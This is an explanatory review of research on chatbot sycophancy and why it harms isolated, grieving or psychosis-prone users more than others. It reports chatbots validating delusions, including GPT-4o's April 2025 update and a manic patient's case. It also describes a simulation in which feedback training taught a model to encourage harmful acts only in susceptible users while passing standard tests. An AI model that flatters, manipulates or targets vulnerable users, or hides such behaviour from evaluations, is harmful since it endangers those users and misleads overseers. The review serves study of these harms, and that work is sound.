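# Uneven Harm from Chatbot Flattery: Vulnerable Users, Resilient Users and Whether Models Should Tell Them Apart

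## What chatbot flattery is and what makes a user vulnerable to it

In artificial intelligence research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. The everyday word for sycophancy is flattery, which fits well enough if it doesn't imply a motive. Human flatterers want something, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot's flattery emerges from training data, optimisation targets and design choices.

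Chatbot flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the user's question involved deception or illegal conduct. Many users probably find such replies briefly pleasing or annoying. Psychiatrists and AI researchers worry that flattery does much more damage to people who are isolated, grieving or prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds despite contrary evidence, are one symptom of psychosis.

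### The forms of flattery

Suppose a woman who has slept badly for a week tells a chatbot that a new colleague is reading her emails. She has no evidence, and it is not true. She says she is frightened and asks how to find out who hired the colleague to do it. The chatbot might praise her by saying how perceptive she is. It might offer emotional validation by saying that a week of feeling frightened must be exhausting, which acknowledges her feeling without endorsing her belief. If it tells her she is right about the emails, that is belief validation. And if it just answers her question, suggesting that she look through the colleague's former employers for the person responsible, it accepts the false premise that somebody hired the colleague to spy, without stating that it agrees.

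A good friend might offer emotional validation too, and it is not sycophantic on its own. It becomes sycophantic when it intensifies the feeling. Du and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a user who is furious at a colleague that they are absolutely right to be that angry and that anyone would feel the same. In practice, people have trouble telling the two kinds of validation apart. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a measure for rating chatbot behaviour where no right answer exists. It divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and reports a consistent link between sycophancy and empathy. Excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the pattern for uncritical agreement was ambiguous. Some of what users like as warmth may therefore be sycophancy.

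*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. Most of the excessive praise in that study was for things users had produced. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that the two behaviours are functionally separate within language models. If so, a developer who reduces compliments has not necessarily affected how often the model validates users' beliefs.

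A model can flatter users by disagreeing with them. Cheng (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective and self-image. In Cheng's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did not. A test that counted only agreement with the user's stated belief as flattery would score that reply as candid.

### Why training on human approval produces it

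Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with human feedback. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer replies that side with the user, the reward model can learn that preference and the tuning can strengthen it. Raters may prefer such replies even when they don't share the user's belief, perhaps just because agreement feels kinder.

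Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the enlargement occurs. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief, let *r* be the reward model's score, and let β stand for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. When β is small,

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × Cov(*A*, *r*),

where the covariance runs over the replies the model would have given before this tuning. Put plainly, flattery grows if agreeing replies earn more on average than correcting ones. It hardly grows where the model already gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes, because there is then little variation for the training to act on.

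To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy became more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. So training on approval favours the truth on most such questions and flattery on a large minority. But these questions are quite different from a frightened person's messages at night. The study doesn't establish how raters judge replies that have no answer key, and I can't say with any confidence.

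Developers can limit the tendency to some extent. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again while stating a preference for the opposite view without arguing for it. The models reversed their answers in 5% to 56% of cases, and the more capable ones did so less often.

### A warning in 2023 and an update in 2025

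Chatbot flattery became a public issue through a single product update. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version praised almost any idea a user proposed, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported outright delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

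In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists harms beyond flattery in the narrow sense: the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

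Before launch, the model did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. Average approval is a poor way to detect harm to a few people, especially if those people enjoy the replies.

In August 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Augustin, Pollak and Morrin in *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), he reasoned that the exchange seems very realistic, while the technology is so hard to understand that it leaves room for paranoia. Flattery became central to the hypothesis later, when *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard,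 2025) named chatbots' tendency to confirm and flatter as the likely cause. A user offers a slightly unusual thought, the chatbot supports it, and over many rounds the user's thoughts may spiral away from reality.

Østergaard describes the 2023 concern as speculation at the time. Clinicians and journalists have since reported cases, and Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, called the hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient". That judgment went further than the evidence supported. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is quite certain of a causal link but calls his opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody tests it. In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues still found no reported case that had established causation.

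### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

A user is vulnerable if a lasting trait or a passing state makes the same reply more likely to harm them, or makes the harm more severe. Traits include schizotypy, a personality pattern that includes a leaning towards odd beliefs and unusual perceptions, and a family history of psychosis. States include sleeplessness, recent drug use and the weeks after a death in the family. Isolation can be either, depending on how long it lasts. Augustin and colleagues collect most of these from the early literature on chatbots and delusions, along with adolescence and the habit of treating the chatbot as a deity. These are candidate risk factors, drawn largely from case material and theory, and nobody has yet reliably measured how much each one raises the risk.

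Traits and states combine to make a user vulnerable. In the diathesis-stress model, a standard account of mental illness, an episode occurs when a person with a predisposition comes under enough strain, and the stronger the predisposition, the less strain is needed. Chatbot use may supply some of that strain. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that a companion available at all hours may disturb sleep and encourage social withdrawal. A user could therefore start at ordinary risk and be at higher risk after some weeks of conversations, partly because of the conversations themselves.

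"Resilient" can therefore only be a relative term. A resilient user is a person with no known raised risk, but people may be unaware of a relative's illness, and someone who has a first psychotic episode has had no earlier one to reveal the risk. A person's state also changes, and almost everyone will at some time lose sleep or grieve for someone close to them. Some of the reported cases concern people with no known psychiatric history, although Augustin and colleagues caution that such histories often come from the patients themselves or from the press.

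### Three ways in which harm can be uneven

Some users may be harmed more because the chatbot flatters them more, even if they are no more susceptible to flattery than others. Augustin and colleagues cite work suggesting that models flatter more when users state a belief with greater certainty and in the first person, as a person with a delusion is likely to do. Flattery also varies by subject. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People with troubles in these areas will therefore encounter more of it. In principle, a model that learns from approval could also learn to flatter only the users who reward it for doing so.

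The same reply can also affect some users more than others. For example, if a chatbot tells a woman that a colleague is spying on her, she might mention it to her sister that evening, and the sister might laugh. A woman with no one to tell might believe it a little more firmly the next day.

Finally, the same psychological effect can do much more harm to some users than to others. If an evening of praise makes two men somewhat more confident in their own judgement, one might argue too long in a meeting, while the other might decide that he no longer needs the medication that keeps him well.

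As a rough model, the expected harm to a user from one exchange is a product:

chance of a flattering reply × chance that the reply changes what the user believes or does × cost of that change.

Because the factors multiply, a user for whom all three are twice as large as for another faces eight times the expected harm. Researchers also need different evidence for each factor. They can study the chatbot's behaviour from transcripts or with simulated users (language models instructed to play a person with a given profile). But they need human participants to measure the effect of a reply, and medical records or follow-up of people's lives to learn how much harm that effect caused.

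### Moderators, and why they are hard to show

A moderator is a characteristic of people that changes the size of an effect. If flattery strengthens false beliefs more in lonely people than in others, loneliness moderates the effect. Much of the writing on vulnerable users makes claims of this kind, often without using the word "moderator". For example, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users' existing vulnerabilities and patterns of use interact with sycophancy and other features of chatbots to produce delusional thinking. The paper calls this mechanism provisional.

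Showing a moderator requires a comparison group. An experiment on lonely people alone could show that flattery affects them, but not that it affects them more than other people. A survey finding that lonely people who use chatbots heavily are unwell would be even weaker evidence, since loneliness may have led to both the heavy use and the illness. A clean design would randomly assign lonely and non-lonely people to a flattering or a plain chatbot, then compare the effect of flattery in the two groups. Case reports cannot show a moderator either, because they describe people who came to harm and, as Augustin and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many equally intensive users did not.

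Detecting a difference between groups also takes many more participants than detecting an average effect. If a study has equal numbers of lonely people and others, and flattery raises confidence in a false belief by 15 points in the lonely group and 5 points in the other, the average effect and the difference between the groups are both 10 points. With *N* participants, and individual scores that vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error is 2σ/√*N* for the average effect but 4σ/√*N* for the difference, because each of the four subgroups (lonely or not, flattered or not) holds only a quarter of the participants and the noise from all four accumulates. Since the standard error is twice as large, the study needs four times as many participants to detect the difference as reliably, or 1,600 people if 400 were enough for the average effect. If the effects were 12 and 8 points, the average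 would still be 10 but the difference would be only 4, and the study would need 25 times as many participants, or 10,000 people.

A difference between vulnerable and resilient users is harder still to detect when vulnerable users are rare. If they make up one in a hundred participants, as they might in a random sample of users, detecting even a 10-point difference takes about a hundred times as many people as detecting a 10-point average effect. Researchers can avoid most of that increase by deliberately recruiting vulnerable people, but this raises ethical problems when the treatment being tested may harm them. A study of ordinary size that finds no difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

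## How repeated agreement strengthens a belief, and why some people are less protected

Most current ideas about which user characteristics might moderate the harm from flattery, and why, come from accounts of how a belief grows stronger over a long conversation. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) give a widely cited account in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They argue that the risk comes from a feedback loop between the user's habits of thought and the chatbot's behavior, and that neither would produce it alone.

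### The feedback loop

The woman in the earlier example, who suspects that a new colleague is reading her emails, comes to the chatbot with some ordinary human tendencies. Confirmation bias leads her to give more weight to whatever fits her suspicion, and motivated reasoning draws her towards conclusions that feel better. She may also treat anything that talks like a person as if it were one.

The chatbot's reply probably supports her and sounds confident. A friend's confidence is some guide to how much the friend knows, but a chatbot often sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

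By her next message, she is more convinced, and perhaps more attached to the chatbot that took her seriously. A language model generates each reply from the whole exchange so far, so the next reply will draw on both her suspicion and the chatbot's endorsement of it. If she asks how the colleague got her password, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with her will suggest a method. In products with a memory feature, some of this exchange can carry over to later conversations.

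The comparison with folie à deux is imperfect. Augustin and colleagues point out that in the classical condition a dominant partner passes on a delusion, whereas a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They would keep the term as a metaphor for beliefs that drift because nobody objects.

As a first test of the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one language model play both user and chatbot in 300 short conversations about a missed lunch invitation. Paranoia in either party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But no real user took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt set personas, some of which reinforced paranoia.

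Real conversations provide better evidence. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many belonged to a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones from either the user or the chatbot more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the logs far better when the user and chatbot could influence each other than when the chatbot only echoed the user.

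The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user started weaker and lasted longer. The largest influence, on average, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. They roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion and raised the user's odds by a factor of about 1.5. So a chatbot that has once endorsed a delusion may keep doing so mainly because of its own earlier messages, even if the user wavers. If so, flattery in the narrow sense is a smaller part of the loop than most public discussion assumes.

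Like case reports, these logs cover only people who came to harm, so they provide little evidence about who is more vulnerable. Mehta and colleagues noticed that the chatbot's influence on users varied less from person to person than users' influence on the chatbot, but it was also much smaller on average. Relative to that average, it varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of about half the mean, compared with about two-fifths for users' influence. Neither figure is precise because the logs cover so few people.

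### How a perfectly rational user can spiral

Does the loop need a flaw in the user's reasoning? Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that it does not. An ideal Bayesian reasoner revises a belief by exactly the amount that new evidence warrants, given what the reasoner assumes about where the evidence comes from. Chandra and colleagues simulated such a user talking to a chatbot about a claim *H* with two possible values, for example that vaccines are safe (*H* = 1, the truth) or dangerous (*H* = 0). Each round of conversation has four steps:

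1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it flatters, choosing whatever report best supports the opinion she has just voiced and inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
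4. The user updates her belief.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

new belief in *H* ∝ P(report | *H*) × old belief in *H*,

where P(report | *H*) is how likely the user thinks the chatbot would be to make that report if *H* were true. A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each report therefore multiplies her odds on the side it favours by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. The chatbot in this model has no aim of persuading her of anything, and only supports whatever she said last.

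Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user, starting at 50%, becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery and found significantly more spirals even when the chatbot flattered in only one reply in ten. When it always flattered, half the users ended up sure of the falsehood and half of the truth, because no real evidence reached them. A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled naive users, but less often, so the extra harm came from fitting the reports to the user's opinion.

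They then tested two remedies. One was a chatbot that could choose among true reports but never invent one. It caused fewer spirals, though still more than an impartial chatbot. The difference comes from how often true evidence favours a false view. Each of the two true pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of favouring it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. When the user has just voiced the false view, a chatbot that always flatters can therefore support it in 64% of rounds without saying anything untrue, while an impartial one would do so in 40%.

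The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might flatter and let her estimate from its replies how often it did. This made spirals much rarer. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of replies, but not when it flattered more often, because users could then detect it. One drawback of combining the two remedies was that informed users were misled more often by selected truths than by inventions, presumably because selection is harder to spot. Still, when Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality*, informing users cut the share who became deluded at a high rate of flattery from roughly 45% to almost none.

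Real users may not behave like the informed user. Chandra and colleagues mention two widely reported cases, in which Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

The simulated user can spiral even though nothing in the model represents illness, so a spiral doesn't logically require illness, and anyone who thinks only ill people are at risk needs some further reason. But the model can't show that healthy people are often at risk. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist, which seems too strong because the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. She can't close the app, look something up or ask someone else, and the naive version of her is wrong about the chatbot from the start. A person with average reasoning and a few friends might resist better.

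The 50% starting point also matters a great deal. Suppose a naive user instead gives the falsehood a 10% chance, and the chatbot always flatters. In the model, she at first voices the true view nine times out of ten, the chatbot agrees, and she grows more confident in it. She reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood in only about 2 conversations in 10,000. So even among perfect reasoners, the model predicts very uneven harm, mostly to people who already half believe the idea or who keep raising it.

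Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method and tested it on people. In their model, the chatbot offers examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples drawn from the world. The average belief across many users doesn't move towards the truth, but each user grows surer of a hypothesis. In the experiment, 557 adults tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot supplied new sequences. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 as the chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule and confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points.

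Nobody selected these participants for illness, which supports the view that the mechanism is general. But the median participant spent about five minutes on a number puzzle with nothing at stake, and a 5-point rise on such a task is far from a delusion.

### What a friend and a little scepticism are worth

A simple example shows how much two ordinary protections can do. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great scientific discovery. Odds are easier to work with here, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each time somebody comments on the idea, he should multiply his odds by

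P(they would say this if the idea were right) ÷ P(they would say this if it were wrong).

A user who thinks his idea has a 10% chance of being good tells a chatbot about it six times, and it agrees each time. If he thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a good idea as with a bad one, each agreement doubles his odds that the idea is good. After six agreements, the odds have risen from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%.

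If he also has a friend who voices doubt three times, and each doubt divides his odds by 4, the three doubts together divide them by 64 and bring him back to 10%. If he has no such friend but knows that the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is equally likely whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and he stays at 10%.

| His final belief in the discovery | Nobody voices doubt | A friend voices doubt three times |
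|---|---|---|
| He doubles his odds at each agreement | 88% | 10% |
| He gives the agreement no weight | 10% | 0.2% |

The friend lowers the odds by the same factor of 64 in both rows, but losing him raises belief in the discovery by 78 percentage points for the man who trusts the chatbot and by only about 10 for the man who discounts it. Either having the friend or discounting the chatbot's agreement is enough to keep the man from believing in the discovery, so isolation is most dangerous for people who also take that agreement at face value.

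Most people probably discount the chatbot's agreement only partly. If each agreement multiplied his odds by only 1.2, six would bring him to just 25%, but twenty would bring him to 81%. Partial scepticism that protects a light user can therefore be too weak to protect a heavy one. The more basic mistake is to count each agreement as independent evidence. If he treated all six as one repeated opinion, his odds would double only once and he would end at 18%.

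The example may be optimistic in assuming that the friend stays sceptical. Konigsberg added to the Chandra model a second person who talks with the user afterwards and treats her as an ordinary honest source. Users who knew about flattery, and so avoided delusion themselves, still passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naive users did. Konigsberg suggests that their views sounded too moderate for anyone to question. Nobody knows how far this result from simulated reasoners holds among real friends, who can have their own opinions.

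### Where each vulnerability might enter the loop

Clinical research has measured several relevant tendencies in patients. How much these tendencies affect conversations with chatbots is still almost entirely hypothetical, and Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, a bias called jumping to conclusions. Dohnány and colleagues cite two meta-analyses on it and suggest that it may reflect giving new information too much weight compared with existing beliefs. If the man in the worked example gave each agreement more weight, tripling his odds instead of doubling them, three agreements would take him to 75% rather than 47%.

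Psychosis might also weaken the friend's influence. Augustin and colleagues link delusions to overmentalising, an exaggerated tendency to see intentions behind what others do. A man who does this may decide that his friend doubts him out of envy. If each doubt then only halved his odds, three doubts would leave him 47% sure rather than 10%. Dohnány and colleagues also speculate that the disordered language of some psychotic or manic users could prompt unusual and undesirable replies from a chatbot, because it is so unlike the text in safety training.

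These biases may not explain cases in people who were previously well. Augustin and colleagues think these cases may have more in common with conspiracy beliefs or recruitment into cults, which result mostly from social influence and a lack of dissenting voices.

Mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, could affect the loop differently. *Chatbots and delusions* hypothesizes that chatbots have a direct effect on mania, separate from their effect on delusions. *When the market asks no price* lists four mechanisms that Østergaard proposed: chatbots may reinforce elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, fuel goal-directed activity and reduce sleep. An elated person may also start with more faith in the idea. If the man in the example started at 30% belief, he would need only four agreements to reach 87%, and with racing thoughts he could get those in a few minutes. He would also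 be more likely to act on the belief, for instance by quitting his job the next morning.

Insecure attachment, a lasting pattern of anxiety about closeness or avoidance of it, could make a person trust the chatbot more and hear from friends less. Dohnány and colleagues reason that a chatbot offers company without the risk of rejection and has no needs of its own to negotiate. Someone who finds people difficult may therefore come to prefer it, and lose the conversations in which another person might have questioned a false belief. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* adds that these easy, responsive exchanges may change what vulnerable users expect of human relationships. The claim about trust has weak support. Dohnány and colleagues report one study of a general-knowledge task in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious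 was a poorer predictor. If that holds more widely, a user who feels nothing for the chatbot but thinks it very intelligent may be just as easily swayed.

Sleep loss may be the easiest of these vulnerabilities for a chatbot to create. Olisaeloka and colleagues name fatigue and sleep deprivation among the conditions in which users drift away from shared reality, although they did not measure either. *a simple model of ai psychosis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that flattery inflates self-esteem, compulsive use then cuts into sleep, and lost sleep can bring on mania in people with bipolar disorder, and sometimes psychosis. This is plausible, and each step could be checked separately, but the post offers it as a hypothesis. Late hours would matter even to someone whose reasoning was unimpaired, because the chatbot still replies when friends are asleep.

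### When illness comes first

The same facts would also fit if heavy chatbot use were an early sign of the illness rather than its cause. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little, talks a great deal and has grand ideas, and a chatbot will reply all night. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Chatbots might be doing the same.

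*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who slept about five hours in total over six nights while talking intensively to ChatGPT. It told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness right now". The episode followed a large dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause, although the transcript alone would suggest that flattery caused his psychosis. He was also not isolated, since his partner and a friend took him to hospital, and he later wrote that he had been ignoring everyone's advice.

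The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed cannot rule out this explanation. Their method tests whether the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Suppose a user in the early stages of an illness hints at an idea, the labelling misses the hint, and the chatbot picks it up and states the idea outright. The chatbot's delusional message would then come before the user's, even though the illness produced both. An experiment that varied the chatbot's replies could separate the two explanations, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke long delusional episodes for research.

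Illness and chatbot use may also worsen each other. Olisaeloka and colleagues find it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Something like this may have happened to Shah and Morrin's patient, whatever started his mania. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice, and agreed to take it only after doctors detained him under mental health law.

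## How chatbots behave with vulnerable users

Provoking delusions in patients would be unethical, so researchers study only the chatbot's replies. They send it messages from simulated users or from the transcripts of people who have already come to harm. These tests mainly concern the first factor in the rough model of harm, the chance of a flattering reply. A chatbot could flatter vulnerable users more than other people, treat everyone alike, or take more care with someone who seems unwell, and models differ in which of these they do.

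### Training that singles out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that a chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to manipulate only those who reward it. The models tested are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about current products, but it shows how such targeting can arise without anybody intending it.

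The researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every test. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. A second language model, standing in for the user, rated the reply thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained version and repeated the cycle. When every simulated user approved of being encouraged, the chatbot learned within a few cycles to encourage violence, theft and drug use, and even to advise users on how to do these things.

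Most real people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into two types, which differed in how they rated replies and in the background the chatbot saw. Susceptible users approved when the chatbot encouraged their wish, and another model wrote a background implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and easy to convince. The other users did not reward harmful encouragement, and their background implied that they were independent and could make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when nothing in the background indicated that the susceptible users were gullible.

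User ratings are the reason. A chatbot that encourages everybody loses the approval of 98% of users, and one that encourages nobody loses the approval of 2%. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users loses nobody's approval, so it rates slightly better than the one that encourages nobody.

A model can learn to single out susceptible people more easily from users' ratings than from paid raters' judgments, because a user's rating comes with a conversation that may reveal a lot about the user. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the person judging its reply, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. OpenAI used users' ratings in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but nobody has shown that the update had this effect.

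Williams and colleagues also ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the retrained models. The scores often barely changed, even when all the simulated users had rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of them had, the retrained model scored no worse than the original, probably because the test questions contained none of the personal details that set off the behaviour. Reading random conversations would work only slightly better. If 2% of conversations go wrong, a tester who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no problem, and would have to read about 150 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

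Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the test scores. A developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The experiment used only simulated users, who gave unusually clear signals about who they were. A real person's susceptibility might take weeks to show and might look much like ordinary friendliness. So the experiment shows that training on user approval can produce targeted harm, but not that any company's training has done so.

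### Warmth and memory

A chatbot may also treat some users worse because of features that developers add on purpose. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The warmer models were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when a user expressed sadness. This can happen without any targeting, because a model that has learned to comfort people will do so more when somebody seems to need it, and agreeing with them is one way to do that. Grieving and depressed people presumably send more sad messages, so they would get more of this agreement, but a resilient user having a bad day would also get more of it.

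Memory can have a similar effect. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to five language models, with and without stored memories of the user. The memories were harmless and came from everyday conversations about things like work, hobbies and plans. Memory raised the models' compliance rates by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms, depending on the model and the memory system. GPT-4o, for example, complied with 14.5% of requests without memory and 25% to 29% with it. For requests involving self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with 1% without memory and 20% to 40% with it.

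Guo and colleagues think that a chatbot's memories of a user supply an innocent reason for a dangerous request. In their example, a chatbot that remembers a user's hiking trips treats such a request as a question about campfires. To test the idea, they gave some users extra conversations about a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money trouble. GPT-4o then complied with more requests, mainly ones related to that theme. These results suggest that remembering a user's depression may make a chatbot more likely to grant a request about self-harm, rather than more careful, because the memory makes the request easier to understand.

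The researchers also reworded the dangerous requests to suit each of ten invented users. Compliance rose most for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine, had the lowest rate and only a slight rise. This fits the idea that bereaved and dependent users get less protection, but two invented people can differ in many other ways. Refusing dangerous requests is also related to flattery but different from it, since a model could refuse every such request and still agree with a user that his neighbours are spying on him.

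### Simulated patients and healthy controls

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used SIM-VAIL to compare how chatbots behave with vulnerable and healthy simulated users. They wrote profiles for five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. They paired each profile with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as agreement with a belief, reassurance, permission for something risky or a close bond with the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of these 30 users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful).

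The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania, less so with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and least with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with users who had psychosis or mania. The chatbots did worst when users glorified an extreme state, sought a close bond or asked for help with something risky, and best when users mainly wanted reassurance. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually got fairly safe replies, but not when they sought to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky.

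The kind of failure also varied between groups. Chatbots tended to encourage dependence and avoidance in users with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. For users with mania or psychosis, the failures more often involved stigmatising replies or support for harming others. A developer could therefore fix the failures that affect one group without helping another.

As a control, the researchers simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved significantly better in those conversations. So the problem was not equally bad for everyone, but the chatbots may have been equally agreeable with everyone. If a healthy man asks a chatbot to confirm that his manager undervalues him, and a man with psychosis asks it to confirm that his manager has bugged his flat, a chatbot that says yes to both has flattered them equally, but only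 the second reply would score as seriously concerning. The comparison therefore doesn't separate how readily a chatbot agrees with someone from how harmful it is to agree with what they say.

The simulated users were told to stay in character and try to make the chatbot fail, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The scores therefore reflect how well chatbots handle a persistent user rather than how often conversations with real patients go wrong.

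Scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. The other chatbots tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test.

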